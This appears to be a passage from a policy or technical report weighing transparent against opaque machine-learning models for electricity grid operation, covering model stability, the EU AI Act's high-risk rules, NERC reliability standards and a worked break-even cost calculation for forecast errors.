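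The instability of trees is a problem for a grid company mostly because a changed tree has to be approved again. An engineer might spend several days auditing the 18-level tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained to switch lines, and retraining the next month could produce a different one. The company could keep the approved tree until there is a reason to change it, or use software to list every state in which the new tree acts differently. Guidotti and Ruggieri propose a routine "stability impact assessment" before anyone relies on an interpretable model.

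### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which EUR-Lex lists as in force, places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. For electricity, that category covers AI that its provider intends as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, this is because a failure could endanger lives and seriously disrupt society and the economy.

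The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly to narrow the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for performance optimisation, automation, service efficiency or convenience do not qualify.

Under this definition, a fault detector that trips a line is probably high-risk because its purpose is to protect people and equipment, while a controller that trades a wind farm's imbalances or lowers a household's bill probably is not. Security assessment is likely to qualify if the provider describes its purpose as preventing dangerous overloads. A day-ahead load forecast is harder to classify, because its usual purpose is to schedule power stations cheaply, but a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout. The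 same model could be high-risk or not depending on the purpose its provider states.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with such cases but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as setting a narrow test, because a system must meet several conditions at once. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. A TSO therefore could not avoid the rules just by having engineers review each security assessment.

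The EU AI Act does not require a transparent model, even for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the company using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. An opaque model with good documentation, SHAP values and a manual override could plausibly meet both articles. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

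Article 14 fits security assessment better than fault detection. An engineer can question an assessment before changing a power station's output, but nobody can override a relay that acts within milliseconds. The Act allows oversight to vary with the risk and the system's autonomy, so for a relay it would mostly mean testing before installation, reviewing each trip and being able to switch to a conventional relay. A readable model would make the review easier, but fault recordings and a simulated replay could serve the same purpose.

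Companies have more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI in electricity supply, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The rules for AI that is a safety component of regulated products, such as machinery, apply from August 2028.

### North American reliability standards

In North America, the reliability body NERC writes mandatory standards, which FERC approves for the United States. These mostly set duties for companies and let them choose their models. One requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Another requires them to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind those assessments, show that quality to control-room staff, and act on problems.

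Neither standard requires a transparent model. An operator could meet the second with an opaque model that flags unfamiliar conditions, while an untested decision tree could fail it despite being readable. The standards are closer to the argument for checking opaque models by other means than to Rudin's proposed restrictions.

### A break-even calculation

If the law leaves the choice open, a company can compare what a transparent model costs with what it saves. The extra cost of its forecast errors over a year is

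extra cost = ΔE × H × s

ΔE is the increase in MAE in megawatts, H is the number of hours and s is the penalty per megawatt-hour of error. The penalty is the difference between the imbalance price and the day-ahead price. For example, a company that is 1 MWh short might pay €90 for it instead of the €80 it would have paid the day before, so the error costs €10.

A transparent model can save money if engineers find faults in it sooner, such as a wrong holiday flag or a broken weather feed, and if it takes less time to audit:

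saving = N × T × D × s + A

N is the number of faults a year, T is how many hours sooner engineers find each one, D is the extra error while a fault lasts, and A is the yearly saving on audits.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company supplies an average of 1,000 MW, and its opaque model has an MAE of 20 MW. The company pays a penalty of €10 per MWh of forecast error. Four faults a year each add 30 MW of error, and engineers find them seven days (168 hours) sooner in the transparent model. Audits of the transparent model take 200 fewer hours a year, at €100 an hour. Finding faults sooner and spending less time on audits saves 4 × 168 × 30 × €10 + €20,000, or about €222,000 a year.

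| Extra error of transparent model | Extra cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 MW) | €88,000 | gain of €134,000 |
| 10% (2 MW) | €175,000 | gain of €46,000 |
| 30% (6 MW) | €526,000 | loss of €304,000 |
| 66% (13.2 MW) | €1,156,000 | loss of €935,000 |

The last two rows use the Karlsruhe benchmark's error gaps for TransnetBW, which are 30% for a GAM that is only as accurate as LightGBM and 66% for the linear model. The company breaks even when the extra error is about 2.5 MW, or 13%.

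An extra error of 1% of load would cost this company €876,000 a year. As a rough check on the penalty, this can be compared with an estimate Yang and colleagues cite of several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt of peak demand for each 1% of error. The two figures are of the same order, because a company's average load is well below its peak.

The break-even point hardly depends on the penalty, because a higher penalty raises the cost of everyday errors and undetected faults together. It depends mostly on T, how much sooner engineers find faults, and there is little evidence about that. If they found faults only two days sooner, the company would break even at an extra error of 4%. In the Brussels battery trial, nobody caught the tree's winter strategy in time, so T was effectively zero.

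Small companies have more reason to accept a less accurate but transparent model, because audits cost about the same whatever the load. For a company with an average load of 50 MW and everything else scaled in proportion, a 10% larger error costs about €9,000 a year. The €20,000 saved on audits covers this even if the transparent model doesn't help engineers find faults sooner. A trader with a large portfolio and several data scientists would probably choose the more accurate model.

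The calculation should also include control-room corrections. If staff correct the GAM's forecasts better than the opaque model's by an average of 1 MW, the improvement is worth another €88,000 a year, but if the GAM makes them overconfident and their corrections are 1 MW worse, the loss is the same amount.

The formula applies the same cost to every megawatt of error, which is wrong in an emergency. According to Yang and colleagues, California's grid operator found that scheduling about 4.5% too little demand the day before was the main cause of its rotating blackouts in August 2020. If a similar failure cut off 45 MW of this company's customers for two hours, at a cost to them of €10,000 per MWh, the damage would be €900,000, about as much as a 10% larger error would cost over five years. A company therefore has to judge separately which model would do better on a record day.

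### Where the criteria conflict

Operators, researchers and regulators mean different things when they call a model adequate.

| | What they want | How they check |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room staff | Forecasts that they can trace and correct, with a range | Daily use |
| Researchers | Low average error, and sometimes stable explanations | Tests on past data |
| EU regulators, for high-risk systems | Output that users can interpret, override and stop, with stated accuracy | Documents and assessments, mostly by the provider |

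Researchers who choose by average error would often prefer a GAM with dozens of heatmaps, such as the one Berrisch and colleagues used for peak demand, but operators would probably find it useless under pressure. Triebe and colleagues, by contrast, excluded all interactions, without measuring how much accuracy they lost. Some companies need an even stricter standard, as in the wind farm study, where removing the terms that experts could not justify reduced performance more than replacing the neural policy with a readable model did.

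Updating a model to keep it accurate when demand changes can make its approval out of date. The adaptive GAMs that EDF researchers tested change with each new batch of load data, and El Mahtout and Ziel updated their linear price models every day, so an auditor who approved last month's version has not reviewed the current one. The company can ask the auditor to approve the update rule instead, with limits on how far each multiplier may move, but tight limits would slow the response to a crisis like the one in 2022.

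The AI Act is strictest where a readable model helps operators least. A relay is probably high-risk under the Act, but nobody reads its model while it works. A day-ahead load forecast may fall outside the high-risk rules, although staff correct it every afternoon and would benefit most from tracing how it was produced. Pressure for transparent forecasting models will therefore probably come more from control rooms and companies' own liability than from the Act.
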